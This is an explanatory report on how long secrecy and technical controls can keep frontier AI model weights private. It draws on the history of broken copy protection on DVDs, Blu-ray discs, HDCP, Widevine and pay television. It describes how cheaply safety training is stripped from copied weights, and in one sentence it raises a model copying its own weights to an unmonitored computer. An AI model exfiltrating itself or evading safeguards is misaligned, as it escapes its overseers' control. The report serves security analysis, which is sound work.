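# How long secrecy and technical access controls can protect frontier AI model weights

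## What model weights are and what keeps them private

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. They determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The large language models behind chatbots and coding agents contain billions or trillions of weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on guarded computers and sell access to the outputs. Anyone who obtained a copy could run the model without the company's permission, so how long the weights stay private matters to the companies, their rivals and governments.

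Most of the concern is about frontier models. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), uses the term for models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. Newer models can surpass a frontier model within months, so it may lose that status while its weights are still protected.

### What is in the file

During training, a program feeds the model a very large body of text, images or other data, measures the error in the model's predictions, and slightly adjusts each of the model's numbers, called weights, to reduce that error. When training ends, the developer saves the weights as a file, which contains only numbers and no readable sentences or rules. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

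The weights are distinct from other things that a developer may want to keep private. The architecture specifies how many layers of calculation the model has and how they connect. Many employees need to know it, and RAND notes that it is small enough for an engineer to carry out in memory. The code consists of the programs that train and run the model. The training data often come from public web pages or commercial suppliers, so the developer rarely has sole control of them. Research ideas, meaning knowledge of which methods worked and which failed, are spread across documents and people's heads.

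A thief who took only the weights would get little of this. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that the weights reveal the architecture and little else about how the developer made the model. The exception is a model that the developer trained on its own internal documents, because the thief could then question the model about them. Banerjee concedes that an intruder who can reach the weights has probably taken many research secrets on the way. Still, the weights alone would give the thief a finished model without the means to build its successor.

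Weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Rebuilding such a model would require the data, the chips and the methods. Someone with a copy of the weights needs only the architecture, which they may be able to infer from the structure of the file, and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the computing cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on hiding weights in a chip's memory, similarly describes weights as the developer's whole investment in "compact, executable form".

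### How large the file is

The size of the file is the number of parameters multiplied by the storage that each one takes. For a hypothetical model of one trillion parameters at one byte each:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

The same model would fill two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 500 gigabytes at half a byte, with some loss of precision. A terabyte fits on a single portable drive. A connection that carries one billion bits per second would move a terabyte, or eight trillion bits, in about two and a quarter hours.

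RAND considers the large size of model weights an advantage for defenders, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than the theft of a password or a page of design notes. This advantage depends on defenders measuring the data that leaves the network and limiting it tightly enough that a patient thief cannot send the weights out in small pieces.

Running the hypothetical model normally requires loading the whole file from a drive into the combined memory of the chips that do the calculation. With 100 gigabytes of memory per chip, that takes at least ten chips. Most home computers could not run it, but a company, a university or a criminal group with money to rent servers could.

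### Why the safeguards do not survive a copy

Developers use filters on their own servers to screen requests and answers, and their staff look for misuse and close accounts. These safeguards don't apply to a copy of the weights run elsewhere. Developers also train the model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to comply.

Retraining of this kind is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several demonstrations. In one, Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model Meta released in 2023. Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly a hundred training examples. The practice was routine by October 2026, when CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that Hugging Face, a website for sharing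 models, listed more than 8,000 of them under the search term "abliterated", which means that someone has removed a model's tendency to refuse requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could do the same to stolen weights and redistribute the result at scale.

Developers can make a copied model harder to misuse by removing harmful material from its training data, since a model that never learned a dangerous skill is harder to adapt for that purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this approach resisted later tampering ten times better than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. It doesn't stop anyone who has the weights from running the model.

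### Closed and open weights

A closed-weight model is one whose developer keeps the weights private and lets others use the model, if at all, through a service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The label "open-source" usually implies that the developer also publishes the training code and data under permissive terms.

Closed models differ in how much they let outsiders do. Bengio and colleagues list four degrees of access: none, use through an application such as a chatbot, use through an application programming interface (API) that lets customers' software send requests, and use through an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning access weakens the safeguards even though customers never receive the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes an experiment in which Zhan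 and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through such a service. The developer of a closed model can still see what customers do and shut the service off. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses that a developer can do neither once a model's weights are open for download. A thief who copies closed weights has the same freedom as someone who downloads an open model, but may be the only outsider with a copy.

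### Secrecy and technical access control

Secrecy and technical access control keep closed weights private. Secrecy means that few people know or hold the information, as with a formula in a company safe. Its strength depends on how many people have the information, how trustworthy they are and how well they guard their copies. Technical access control lets many people or machines use the information, but under rules that software or hardware enforces. A streaming service, for example, sends a film to millions of homes and uses software meant to let customers watch it without keeping a copy.

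Closed weights rely on both secrecy and technical access controls to stay private. In a press release on its study, RAND (2024) urged developers to gather all copies on a limited number of systems and authorise fewer people to access them, both secrecy measures. Its list also includes access controls, such as monitoring those systems, hardening the interfaces through which programs use the weights, and adopting confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted even while processing it. RAND judged in May 2024 that no measure on its list was in wide use and that all were feasible within a year.

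A model earns money only while it runs, so its developer cannot lock the weights away and rely on secrecy alone. Customers expect the service to be online at all hours. *CloakLM* describes how answering their requests means spreading the work over rented chips, shared data centres and distant sites, where the same weights stay unchanged in memory through millions of requests. Each additional site is another place where the weights could leak, and access controls have to make up for the lost secrecy.

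Secrecy usually fails at one holder, through a bribe, a careless employee or a break-in, while an access control can fail everywhere at once, because a flaw in a chip or program is present in every copy of that design. Customers of a closed model still have less to attack than buyers of a protected disc, because they receive only the model's answers. The disc and the player together contain everything needed to show the film, so an attacker can work on them at home for years.

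### Durability, and why a loss is permanent

Durability here means how long a protection holds before an unauthorised party has a usable copy. A cloud company that stores the weights under contract is authorised, so its copy does not end that period, but the weights could also be stolen or leaked from there. A stolen encrypted file is unusable without its key, but it may become usable if the thief later obtains the key or if the encryption weakens. The second possibility is no longer remote. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency called unspecified discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, although a joint statement with other US officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread.

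A developer cannot recall its weights once someone else has even one usable copy. A bank can cancel a stolen card and an administrator can replace a stolen password, because both work only while some system accepts them. Weights run on any suitable computer without anyone's approval. If a copy reaches the public internet, hosting sites can delete it, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual users, but determined users will have saved the file or posted it elsewhere. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that deliberately released weights "cannot be withdrawn", and the same is true of weights released by accident. After a loss, a developer can improve its security to protect its next model, but the lost model keeps all its abilities.

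### Four ways that protection stops mattering

Theft is the most familiar way for weights to leak. Someone without permission gets into the system, or gets an insider to help, and takes the file. Experts usually worry about criminals, competitors and states, and rank their abilities against a five-step scale of security levels. Banerjee adds that the model itself might copy its weights to a computer that nobody monitors.

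A leak occurs when a party that legitimately holds the weights passes them on. This can happen even when access controls work perfectly, because the leaker has permission to read the file. Since a leak does not require a theft, two findings that appear to conflict can both be true. RAND wrote in 2024 that a model near the front of the field had already leaked irreversibly once, and perhaps twice. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

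Outsiders can also copy a model through its public interface, without access to the weights file. The main method is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one so that it acquires similar abilities. The new model has its own weights and is usually somewhat weaker than the original. Amodei argues that large distillation campaigns can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the best US models, but not level with them. His company has an interest in the matter because it sells access to such models, but the mechanism is not in dispute. Guarding the file more closely does not prevent distillation, because the outputs are what the company sells.

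Finally, another developer may build an equal model independently. The original weights may then stay private for decades without keeping the ability out of other hands. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported an estimate that the best closed models led the best open-weight ones by less than a year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, put the lead at only several months. If an equal model is free to download after six months, keeping the original weights private for ten years keeps the ability scarce for only six months. These figures compare released models, however, and Banerjee points out that a model still in internal use may be the better target, particularly if it speeds up AI research.

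### The evidence, and the thefts missing from it

No one has observed protected frontier model weights for long enough to measure directly how long the protection lasts. There are several kinds of indirect evidence, each with different weaknesses.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases of broken copy protection and stolen secrets | How long real protections held against people who wanted to break them | Whether weights at a few sites would fare like discs in millions of homes |
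| Mathematical models of leakage and cost | How risk changes with the number of holders, the years and the value of the prize | The true inputs, which the modeller often has to guess |
| Expert estimates | Judgements that draw on private or classified experience | Whether those judgements are accurate, above all for the most capable attackers |
| Laboratory experiments | That an attack works, and at what cost, under stated conditions | How often anyone uses it on a real company, and whether the company would notice |
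| The record of AI developers | What has happened to actual weights | Thefts that nobody discovered or disclosed |

The gap in the last row affects most of the others. Copying a file leaves the original in place and working, so the owner may not notice the theft. RAND observes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate how feasible and how frequent such attacks are.

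The public record overrepresents leaks and underrepresents espionage, because posting weights online reveals the loss, while a state that steals them has reasons to keep quiet. These include the diplomatic damage it could suffer and the likelihood, which Banerjee raises, that the developer would recognise its own model if the state offered it to the public.

Reporting laws do little to reveal thefts of model weights. California requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but they have to report the unauthorised removal of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will see only anonymised totals, in yearly summaries that begin in 2027.

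If most thefts of model weights stay secret, a public record with no thefts is weak evidence that thefts are rare. Suppose thefts occur independently at an average rate of λ per developer per year, and a fraction d of them ever becomes public. Over T developer-years (ten developers for one year, or one for ten), the chance that the public record contains no thefts is e^(−dλT). This chance falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 3/(dT), so an empty record is reasonable evidence against any higher rate. With ten developer-years and perfect detection, it would be evidence against rates above 0.3 thefts per developer per year. If only one theft in five becomes public, it is evidence only against rates above 1.5, and a developer that lost its weights every year could easily have no thefts on the public record.

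## How copy protection on discs and streams was broken

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology meant to let customers play digital films, music or books without being able to copy them. Film studios have sent protected copies to millions of homes since the 1990s, and the people who broke the protection often published what they found, so there is a long public record of attacks on technical access controls. Much of this record concerns four systems: CSS on DVDs, AACS on high-definition discs, HDCP on the cables between players and screens, and Widevine on streaming services.

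### Why the player has to hold the key

DRM begins by encrypting the film, so that a copy is useless without the key. Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* (2020), a security textbook chapter, explains that the seller then usually issues a licence containing the key, in a form that only one customer's player can unlock, along with rules on what the customer may do. The seller relies on the player to follow those rules.

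Encryption normally protects a message between two people from a third who intercepts it. In DRM, the person who receives the film is also the one who might copy it, and they own the machine that decrypts it. The machine needs the key to show the film, so the key has to be somewhere inside it, at least while the film plays.

The maker of the player can only make the key hard to find. In a computer program, the maker usually obfuscates the code, tangling it so that people cannot follow it. In a dedicated device, the maker can keep the key inside a chip that resists probing. An AI developer faces the same problem whenever it puts an encrypted copy of its weights on hardware that someone else controls.

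### CSS: a weak cipher that nobody could replace

The consumer electronics industry introduced the DVD in 1996. Hollywood would not release its best films on DVD without copy protection, so the industry added the Content Scramble System (CSS) at the last minute. Anderson reports that arguments over CSS delayed the launch and that its designers worked in a rush.

CSS used a 40-bit key, short enough to comply with US export rules, with 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible values. But the cipher was so weak that Anderson puts the effective key length at 16 bits, or 65,536 possibilities, which a home computer could try in moments. Specialists already knew that CSS was vulnerable when DVDs went on sale.

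DVD copy protection was publicly broken in 1999, when Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, reconstructed its secret algorithm from a finished product and wrote a decryption program called DeCSS. Scientific American's *Déjà Vu Disks* explains that the program let unlicensed machines play DVDs.

Some of the demand for DeCSS came from people who wanted to watch discs they had bought. The DVD consortium required makers of player software to obfuscate their code, which was incompatible with Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read. Linux users had to break CSS or switch to Windows. DVDs also carried region codes, meant to stop a disc sold in one part of the world from playing in another, and customers preferred players that could ignore them. Anderson writes that every manufacturer therefore wanted to sell the second most insecure player on the market, so that it would attract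 buyers without being the one Hollywood singled out.

The industry obtained injunctions against people who posted DeCSS, and supporters responded by printing the code on T-shirts and putting it into songs. Norway prosecuted Johansen, who won an acquittal on appeal in 2003. The industry could not repair CSS, because a new cipher would have made new discs unplayable on every DVD player already sold and would not have protected existing discs. The breaking of CSS was a class break, a single discovery that defeats every copy or device of the same design.

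### AACS: replacing keys after each break

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protected HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, used a standard, well-tested cipher with 128-bit keys. Its designers expected attackers to extract keys, so they made the system renewable. After a break, the licensing authority could change the keys on new discs to protect them.

AACS has several layers of keys, as CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, explained in 2007. Each film is encrypted with its own title key, and the disc carries several copies of that key, each encrypted under a different processing key. Every player contains secret device keys, from which it can calculate some of the processing keys. It uses one of these to decrypt a copy of the title key, which then decrypts the film. Someone who extracts a player's device keys can therefore decrypt every disc that the player can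 play, whereas a title key decrypts only one film.

To shut out a compromised player, the authority changes the encrypted copies of the title key on future discs so that the player can't unlock any of them. This has to work even if the player is never online. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) provided the solution. Stateless receivers are devices that keep no record of earlier messages. Lotspiech gives the disc player as an example, since the only message it receives is the disc in the tray.

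The AACS version, called subset-difference revocation, arranges all players at the tips of a branching tree. It has a key for every group that consists of all the players on one branch except those on a smaller branch within it. Each player can calculate the keys of the groups it belongs to and no others. With eight players, numbered 1 to 8, the authority can shut out player 3 by encrypting the title key once, for "1 to 8 except 3". To shut out players 3 and 6, it encrypts the key twice, for "1 to 4 except 3" and "5 to 8 except 6". Shutting out r players never takes more than 2r − 1 encrypted copies, however many players exist. A disc could exclude a thousand players with fewer than 2,000 copies, whereas encrypting the key separately for each of ten million permitted players would take ten million.

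The first HD DVDs went on sale in April 2006. In December an anonymous programmer known as muslix64 released a program that could decrypt them if the user supplied their title keys, and people began to publish those keys. In February 2007 another programmer, Arnezami, extracted a processing key from a player program on a PC. Processing keys should have differed between discs, but because of what Princeton CITP called a strange quirk in how they were chosen, this one opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on the market. The attackers got the keys without breaking the cipher, by finding them in the memory of ordinary computers, where player programs had to put them to play the discs.

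Schneier wrote at the time in *More AACS Cracking* that the interesting question was how well the two formats would recover. In April 2007, the authority announced that it had revoked the keys of two popular PC players, whose users then had to install updates to watch new films. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), this took three months because player manufacturers had a contractual right to 90 days' notice before the authority blacklisted their keys, and even without that clause, making and shipping new discs would have taken at least several weeks.

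The first discs to exclude the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May 2007. On 17 May SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, updated its product to copy them. SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the authority had blacklisted all the others. *Latest AACS key cracked a week before release*, a mailing-list post from that week, adds that the program had worked on preview copies of the *Matrix* trilogy.

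Later versions of AACS worked somewhat better for the studios. One released in April 2008 lasted five days and one from August 2008 failed on the day of release, but two from that autumn lasted about six months before anyone published their keys. These figures may overstate how long AACS held, because a company like SlySoft could have had working keys earlier without publishing them.

Revocation also had limits that faster replacement could not remove. Princeton CITP's *AACS: Game Theory of Blacklisting* notes that revocation protects only discs the studios have not yet made, and that the authority first has to learn which player the keys came from. (AACS included traitor tracing, which marks copies to identify the source of a leak.) The post also describes an attacker who keeps a player's device keys secret and releases title keys for a few films a week. If the authority blacklists that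 player, the attacker no longer has a reason to keep the device keys secret and can publish them, which unlocks every older disc. The authority may therefore do better to tolerate a slow leak, and an attacker who understands this can leak just slowly enough to avoid a response.

By 2022, the title-by-title approach had produced a public database of more than 20,000 keys for individual discs, according to *Content Protection*, a set of university lecture slides by Krzyzanowski. Revoking a player does not disable these keys, since each one decrypts a disc that people already own. PC players for the later 4K discs kept their keys in protected hardware.

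### HDCP: forty keys that revealed all the others

A player sends the decrypted film to the screen over a cable, where someone could record it. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts the signal on that cable. Intel published the first HDCP specification, *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, in February 2000. By the end of 2001, *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, by Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, had shown how to derive every key in the system from about forty of them.

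Each HDCP device has two lists of 40 numbers. The public list, v, consists of twenty ones and twenty zeros, and the device sends it to anything it connects to. The private list, u, consists of 40 secret numbers of 56 bits each. When devices A and B connect, A adds up the twenty private numbers that stand where B's public list has a one, and B does the same with A's public list. Both keep only the last 56 bits of the total. They arrive at the same number K, which serves as their shared secret:

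K = u_A · v_B = u_B · v_A

The totals agree because the licensing authority calculates every private list from one secret table, S, with 40 rows and 40 columns. The table is symmetric, so the number in row 3, column 8 is the same as the number in row 8, column 3. Each device's private list is the sum of the twenty rows that its public list marks with a one:

u_A = S v_A

A smaller version shows the weakness. Its secret table has three rows, (1, 2, 3), (2, 5, 4) and (3, 4, 6), and every public list has two ones.

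| Device | Public list | Private list |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | row 1 + row 2 = (3, 7, 7) |
| B | (1, 0, 1) | row 1 + row 3 = (4, 6, 9) |
| C | (0, 1, 1) | row 2 + row 3 = (5, 9, 10) |

If A and B connect, A adds its first and third private numbers, 3 + 7 = 10, and B adds its first and second, 4 + 6 = 10. The results match, so the scheme works. But anyone who has all three private lists can recover the whole table. Calculating A + B − C gives (2, 4, 6), which is twice row 1. Subtracting row 1 from A's and B's lists then gives the other two rows.

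The real table has 40 × 40 = 1,600 secret numbers. Each device's private list supplies 40 equations about them, so 40 devices supply 1,600, which a desktop computer can solve in seconds. The 40 public lists have to be independent, meaning that none repeats information in the others. (Since every public list contains exactly twenty ones, the equations leave a little ambiguity about S, but it does not affect any valid key.) Crosby and colleagues tested 10,000 random sets of each size. Sets of 40 devices were sufficient 29.5 per cent of the time, sets of 42 devices 77.3 per cent, 44 devices 94 per cent and 50 devices 99.9 per cent. Devices give out their public lists freely, so an attacker could also check the lists for independence in advance and then open only the devices needed.

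A list of 40 bits can contain exactly 20 ones in about 138 billion ways, and anyone who has the table can calculate the private list for each of them. They can then decrypt the signal between any two devices or imitate any device. Revoking an attacker's key becomes useless, because the attacker can calculate another.

Wide distribution made this design insecure because every device sold contained part of the master secret. An attacker needed forty pairs of lists to reconstruct the whole table, and HDCP was meant for every high-definition screen and player in the world. Attackers did not need to open devices to get the lists, because the licence agreement let a manufacturer buy 10,000 pairs for $16,000, which works out to $64 for forty.

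The designers had accepted the risk to save money. They wanted HDCP to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic switching elements of a chip, and invented their own method instead of using an established one. Giving each device an independent key would have avoided this failure. Independent keys cannot protect model weights in the same way, because every holder of a usable copy has the whole model. An attacker needs to compromise only one holder, whereas breaking HDCP required compromising forty devices.

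The 2001 analysis had little visible effect. Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) observed that Hollywood was still relying on HDCP, as it had planned five years earlier. In September 2010 someone posted the master key online, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. The poster could have solved the equations or copied the table from inside the licensing organisation.

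The damage in the following months was limited. The cryptographer Paul Kocher, quoted in the trade publication Cablefax, expected someone to build a recorder within a few years but said that capturing uncompressed video took special hardware and considerable engineering. Pirates had easier sources of video. A second version of HDCP with better encryption already existed, though two years later Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012) found no serious public review of its cryptography. Kocher worried more about compatibility. As long as people kept their old televisions, set-top boxes would have to support the broken version, and an attacker could trick a newer box into using it.

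### Widevine: less to steal on weaker devices

Streaming services have an advantage over disc publishers because the player has to contact a server to get the key for each film. Widevine, which Google bought in 2010, is the most widespread system of this kind. *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (Patat, Sabt and Fouque, 2022) reports that more than five billion devices use it. Widevine's current design works on phones running Android 4.4, released in 2013, or later.

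Widevine has several security levels. At level 1, decryption and video processing take place inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the chip isolated from the rest of the device and its owner. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (2023) explains that each level 1 device has its own root key, which the factory installs in encrypted form. Level 3 is for devices without a TEE and relies on obfuscated software alone. Services can send different versions of a film to different devices, and Krzyzanowski notes that level 3 devices usually get 480p or lower, about DVD resolution.

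Attackers broke the software level first. *Looney Tunes* (2021), a study of music streaming in India, dates the earliest public claim to January 2019, when the researcher David Buchanan announced on Twitter that he had broken this level. The security company Fidus then reported that it had decrypted an episode of a Netflix series. Neither published a working tool. A piracy group also claimed to be copying films from Netflix and Amazon.

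Patat and colleagues later recovered the level 3 root key without untangling the code that hid it. An attacker can derive all the other keys from this one. The software has to load the key to use it, and they knew when it would do so from the level 1 program, which Google had not obfuscated and which still contained debugging messages. They also found that Netflix was unknowingly sending its audio tracks without encryption.

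Recovery was easier than it had been for discs. The researchers reported their findings and handed over the extracted keys so that the companies could revoke them. A streaming service can refuse a revoked device the next time it requests a film, with no new discs to ship. Because level 3 devices receive only low-resolution video, breaking one does not expose the high-definition version. Level 1 was not necessarily secure, however. Patat and colleagues called it harder to compromise, but they also counted 25 publicly catalogued flaws in Widevine software between 2014 and their study.

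The split into levels works because a film has versions of different quality, and the studio can withhold the best one from less secure devices. An AI developer can do something similar by installing a smaller model on hardware it does not trust. But to run its best model there, it has to put that model's full weights on the hardware.

### One copy is enough

Better engineering could have prevented some of these failures, but a 2002 paper by four Microsoft engineers argued that it would not have changed the outcome. Biddle, England and colleagues presented the paper, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, at a workshop on DRM, as LWN reported at the time in *Microsoft examines the Darknet*. By "darknet" they meant all the ways people share copies, from swapping discs to file-sharing networks.

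The argument rests on three assumptions. First, some users will be able to copy any widely distributed work, either because they are experts or because the work leaks before anyone protects it. Second, people will copy things when it is possible and interesting. Third, fast connections link users to one another. If all three hold, the first extracted copy spreads to everyone who wants it, and most of those people never have to defeat the protection themselves.

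Biddle and colleagues describe a DRM system as "break-once, break everywhere" if what an attacker learns from breaking one player can be used to break all the others. Their main example was CSS, the encryption used on DVDs. Giving each device its own key can help resist this, but a pirate who extracts a film from one device can still share it. A 2002 Freedom to Tinker post on the paper called this "break once, infringe anywhere", and concluded that copy protection would have to be perfect to work where file sharing is widespread. Updating the protection after a break doesn't help with copies already in circulation.

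According to the paper, the effectiveness of DRM depends on how fast copies spread. If all interested users could share instantly, even sophisticated DRM would be ineffective. If people shared only within small, isolated groups, even a weak system would work well, because someone in each group would have to break it again. Real networks lie in between, and the paper predicted that file size would matter. In 2002 people could easily share a song, but downloading a film took determination, and they could rent one for a few dollars. The weights of a large model are far bigger than a film, but connections are also much faster now, and a thief may need to reach only one buyer or government.

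Biddle and colleagues limit their argument to works that reach thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, and set aside military and industrial secrets. Their first assumption is plausible for films because, among millions of customers, some will have the skill and motive to extract a copy. It is much less certain for weights held at a handful of sites whose operators the developer knows. But once a copy leaks, the rest of the argument applies to weights as well as to films. The case for keeping weights private therefore depends heavily on keeping the number of holders small.

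### Whether delay was enough

Studios kept using DRM long after these breaks, which was defensible. Protection may be worth having if it delays copying until a film has earned most of its money, or makes copying inconvenient enough that most people pay.

Princeton CITP's *AACS: Modeling the Battle* worked out how much delay a studio would need. Let L be the commercial life of a disc and C the average time an attacker takes to compromise a new player. In a simplified version of the model, the extra revenue from protection declines exponentially after release, and the chance that protection still holds after time t is e^(−t/C). The share of that revenue which the studio keeps is

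∫₀^∞ (1/L) e^(−t/L) e^(−t/C) dt = C / (C + L)

The full model, in which attackers can hold a break in reserve, gives approximately the same result. If discs sell for about 12 weeks and attackers need three weeks per player, the studio keeps 3/15, or 20 per cent, of what perfect protection would have added. If attackers need 26 weeks, roughly what the two best AACS versions of 2008 achieved, it keeps 68 per cent. Princeton CITP had no good data but guessed that attackers would need weeks and discs would sell for months, which was bad news for AACS. A reader replied that few titles stayed on the DVD sales chart for more than five weeks, so the sales period might be only two or three weeks, which would make even short delays valuable.

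Another reader noticed that the formula gives zero for DVDs, because attackers could copy any new DVD on the day of release, yet studios still thought CSS was worth having. The formula left out the inconvenience of copying and sharing. Copying a DVD required software that shops could not openly sell, because the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibited tools for circumventing copy protection. Sending a four-gigabyte film to a friend took hours over a home connection.

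DVD sales partly support the studios' case. Biddle and colleagues wrote that protected DVDs had succeeded beyond the industry's wildest expectations, and by 2008, nine years after DeCSS, Disney was making most of its money from them. These sales show that a business can thrive after its copy protection fails, but they are weaker evidence that the protection helped, because nobody knows how DVDs would have sold without it. Protection can also reduce sales. The Princeton researchers could not play their own HD DVDs on their computers because AACS did not accept their video cards. Biddle and colleagues argued that sellers should compete with piracy on convenience and low cost, and the industry eventually moved in that direction with subscription streaming.

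The commercial defence applies only partly to AI companies. A company whose weights leaked could probably keep many of its customers, since most businesses would rather pay for a reliable, legal service than run a stolen model. Studios can tolerate piracy as long as enough people pay, and a few pirated copies do them little harm. But a single copy of a model's weights held by a hostile state or a criminal group may be the outcome that the protection was meant to prevent, and good sales afterwards would not make up for the loss. Delaying a theft still has some value if rivals will soon have equal models anyway.

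### How long each system lasted

The table gives the time from launch to the first publicly known break. Some private breaks probably came earlier. SlySoft kept at least one key in reserve, and Crosby and colleagues mention that the cryptographer Niels Ferguson found weaknesses in HDCP but withheld them for fear of US copyright law.

| System | Time to first public break | Cause | Was recovery possible? |
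|---|---|---|---|
| CSS (DVD, 1996) | About 3 years | A weak secret cipher that one person could reverse engineer | No. Existing players and discs depended on the broken cipher |
| AACS (HD DVD and Blu-ray, 2006) | About 8 months for single films, 10 months for all discs then on sale | PC players held keys in memory that their owners could read | In part. New keys protected new discs for anything from no time to about six months, and older discs stayed open |
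| HDCP version 1 (video cables, 2000) | Under 2 years on paper, about 10 years until the master key appeared | All device keys came from one table that about forty of them could reveal | Not for version 1. Version 2 replaced it, but older televisions kept the broken version in use |
| Widevine level 3 (streaming, 2013) | About 5 years | Only obfuscated software hid the root key | Largely. Services could refuse revoked devices and already limited this level to low resolution, but could not recall copied films |

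## How long protection lasted on consoles, pay television and games

Pay-television companies, console makers and game publishers also had to protect material on machines their customers owned. Hackers broke most of their systems, but some lasted much longer than the protection on discs, and others were secured again after each break. Broadcasters limited piracy for years by replacing one cheap part. Nobody publicly took control of the deepest layer of Microsoft's Xbox One for more than twelve years.

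### Pay television and the replaceable card

The French channel Canal+ began scrambling its broadcasts in 1984. It shifted each line of the picture by an amount that depended on a key, which changed every month. Diehl's *Content Protection: From Past to Future* (2007), a brief history by an engineer at the electronics company Thomson, reports that the key was short enough for viewers to find by trial and error and that plans for pirate decoders soon circulated. The US channel HBO had similar trouble with the system it adopted in 1985.

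At the end of the 1980s, European broadcasters used a set-top box to unscramble the picture and a smart card, a plastic card with a chip in it, to supply the box with keys. The designers assumed that hackers would eventually break the system, so they put the secrets in the card, which was cheap to replace. *Copyright and DRM* points out that replacing every set-top box after each break would have made much less economic sense.

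Broadcasters controlled subscribers' cards through messages hidden in the television signal, which could carry only about ten a second. At that rate, authorising five million subscribers individually would take about six days, so operators mostly sent messages to switch off the cards of people who had stopped paying. Some hobbyists built devices that blocked these messages. In another break, someone bought a second-hand PC and recovered a pay-TV operator's entire subscriber management system, including its master keys, from the hard disk. Enthusiasts could then write software that imitated a card and ignored the switch-off messages.

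Commercial pirates extracted the secrets from genuine cards and sold clones. In the mid-1990s clones typically appeared within months of a new card's release. A replacement cost several dollars per subscriber, and most subscriptions were under $20 a month, so operators did not want to issue new cards more than once a year. By the middle of 1995 Sky, the main UK satellite broadcaster, was losing 5 per cent of its revenue to pirate cards. Most of these cards came by mail order from Dublin, because selling them was not yet illegal in Ireland.

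Between card replacements, operators used the live signal to attack clones. They bought pirate cards, looked for differences from the genuine ones, and broadcast a small program for every card to run. Only a genuine card would calculate the correct key for the picture. The program could exploit even an accidental difference in timing between genuine and cloned cards.

The best-known countermeasure came on 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, when the US satellite broadcaster DirecTV disabled a very large number of hacked cards at once. For months it had sent out small pieces of code that seemed harmless on their own, and pirates had to accept them to keep their cards working. Together, the pieces formed the program that DirecTV used to disable the cards.

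Operators also learned when to act against pirates. *Copyright and DRM* explains that it was better to let a pirate build up a large customer base before switching off the pirate's cards, because by then the pirate would have driven out competitors and would lose more credibility. But waiting too long could give the pirate enough money to become a lasting problem. One cable company advertised a free T-shirt but hid the telephone number from its paying viewers, so the callers were the pirates' customers.

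Eurocrypt, one of the European pay-television systems, could use a tree of shared keys to shut out a copied card, much as AACS later did for discs. Even with ten million customers, it could give every other card a new key in fewer than 50 messages.

Manufacturers eventually built secret algorithms into the circuits of pay-television cards. Pirates then had to reconstruct thousands of logic gates, which only a few laboratories could do. The industry hired many of them as consultants and also took pirates to court. Chris Cary, a British pirate, had paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse engineer Sky's card. The British authorities did not want to prosecute, so Sky brought a private prosecution and won. When Cary fled an open prison, Sky's detectives found him in New Zealand.

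The scrambling itself was also weak. Neighbouring lines of a television picture look alike, so a computer can reassemble a scrambled picture without any keys. Doing this live took a university supercomputer in 1995, but a PC could manage it by 2000. The major operators moved to digital encryption in the early 2000s, just in time. A protection that depends on the high cost of computing can expire on a fairly predictable schedule even if nobody finds a new flaw.

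Broadcasters could recover from all these breaks because a pirate card was useless without new broadcasts, whereas stolen weights will run without anything further from the developer.

### Three consoles

Console makers often sell their machines at a loss and make their money from games, so piracy threatens the whole business. Their main defence is to make consoles run only software that carries the maker's digital signature. The boot ROM, a small program built permanently into the chip at the factory, verifies the next program before starting it, and that program verifies the one after. If an attacker defeats the boot ROM's check, all the later checks can be defeated too.

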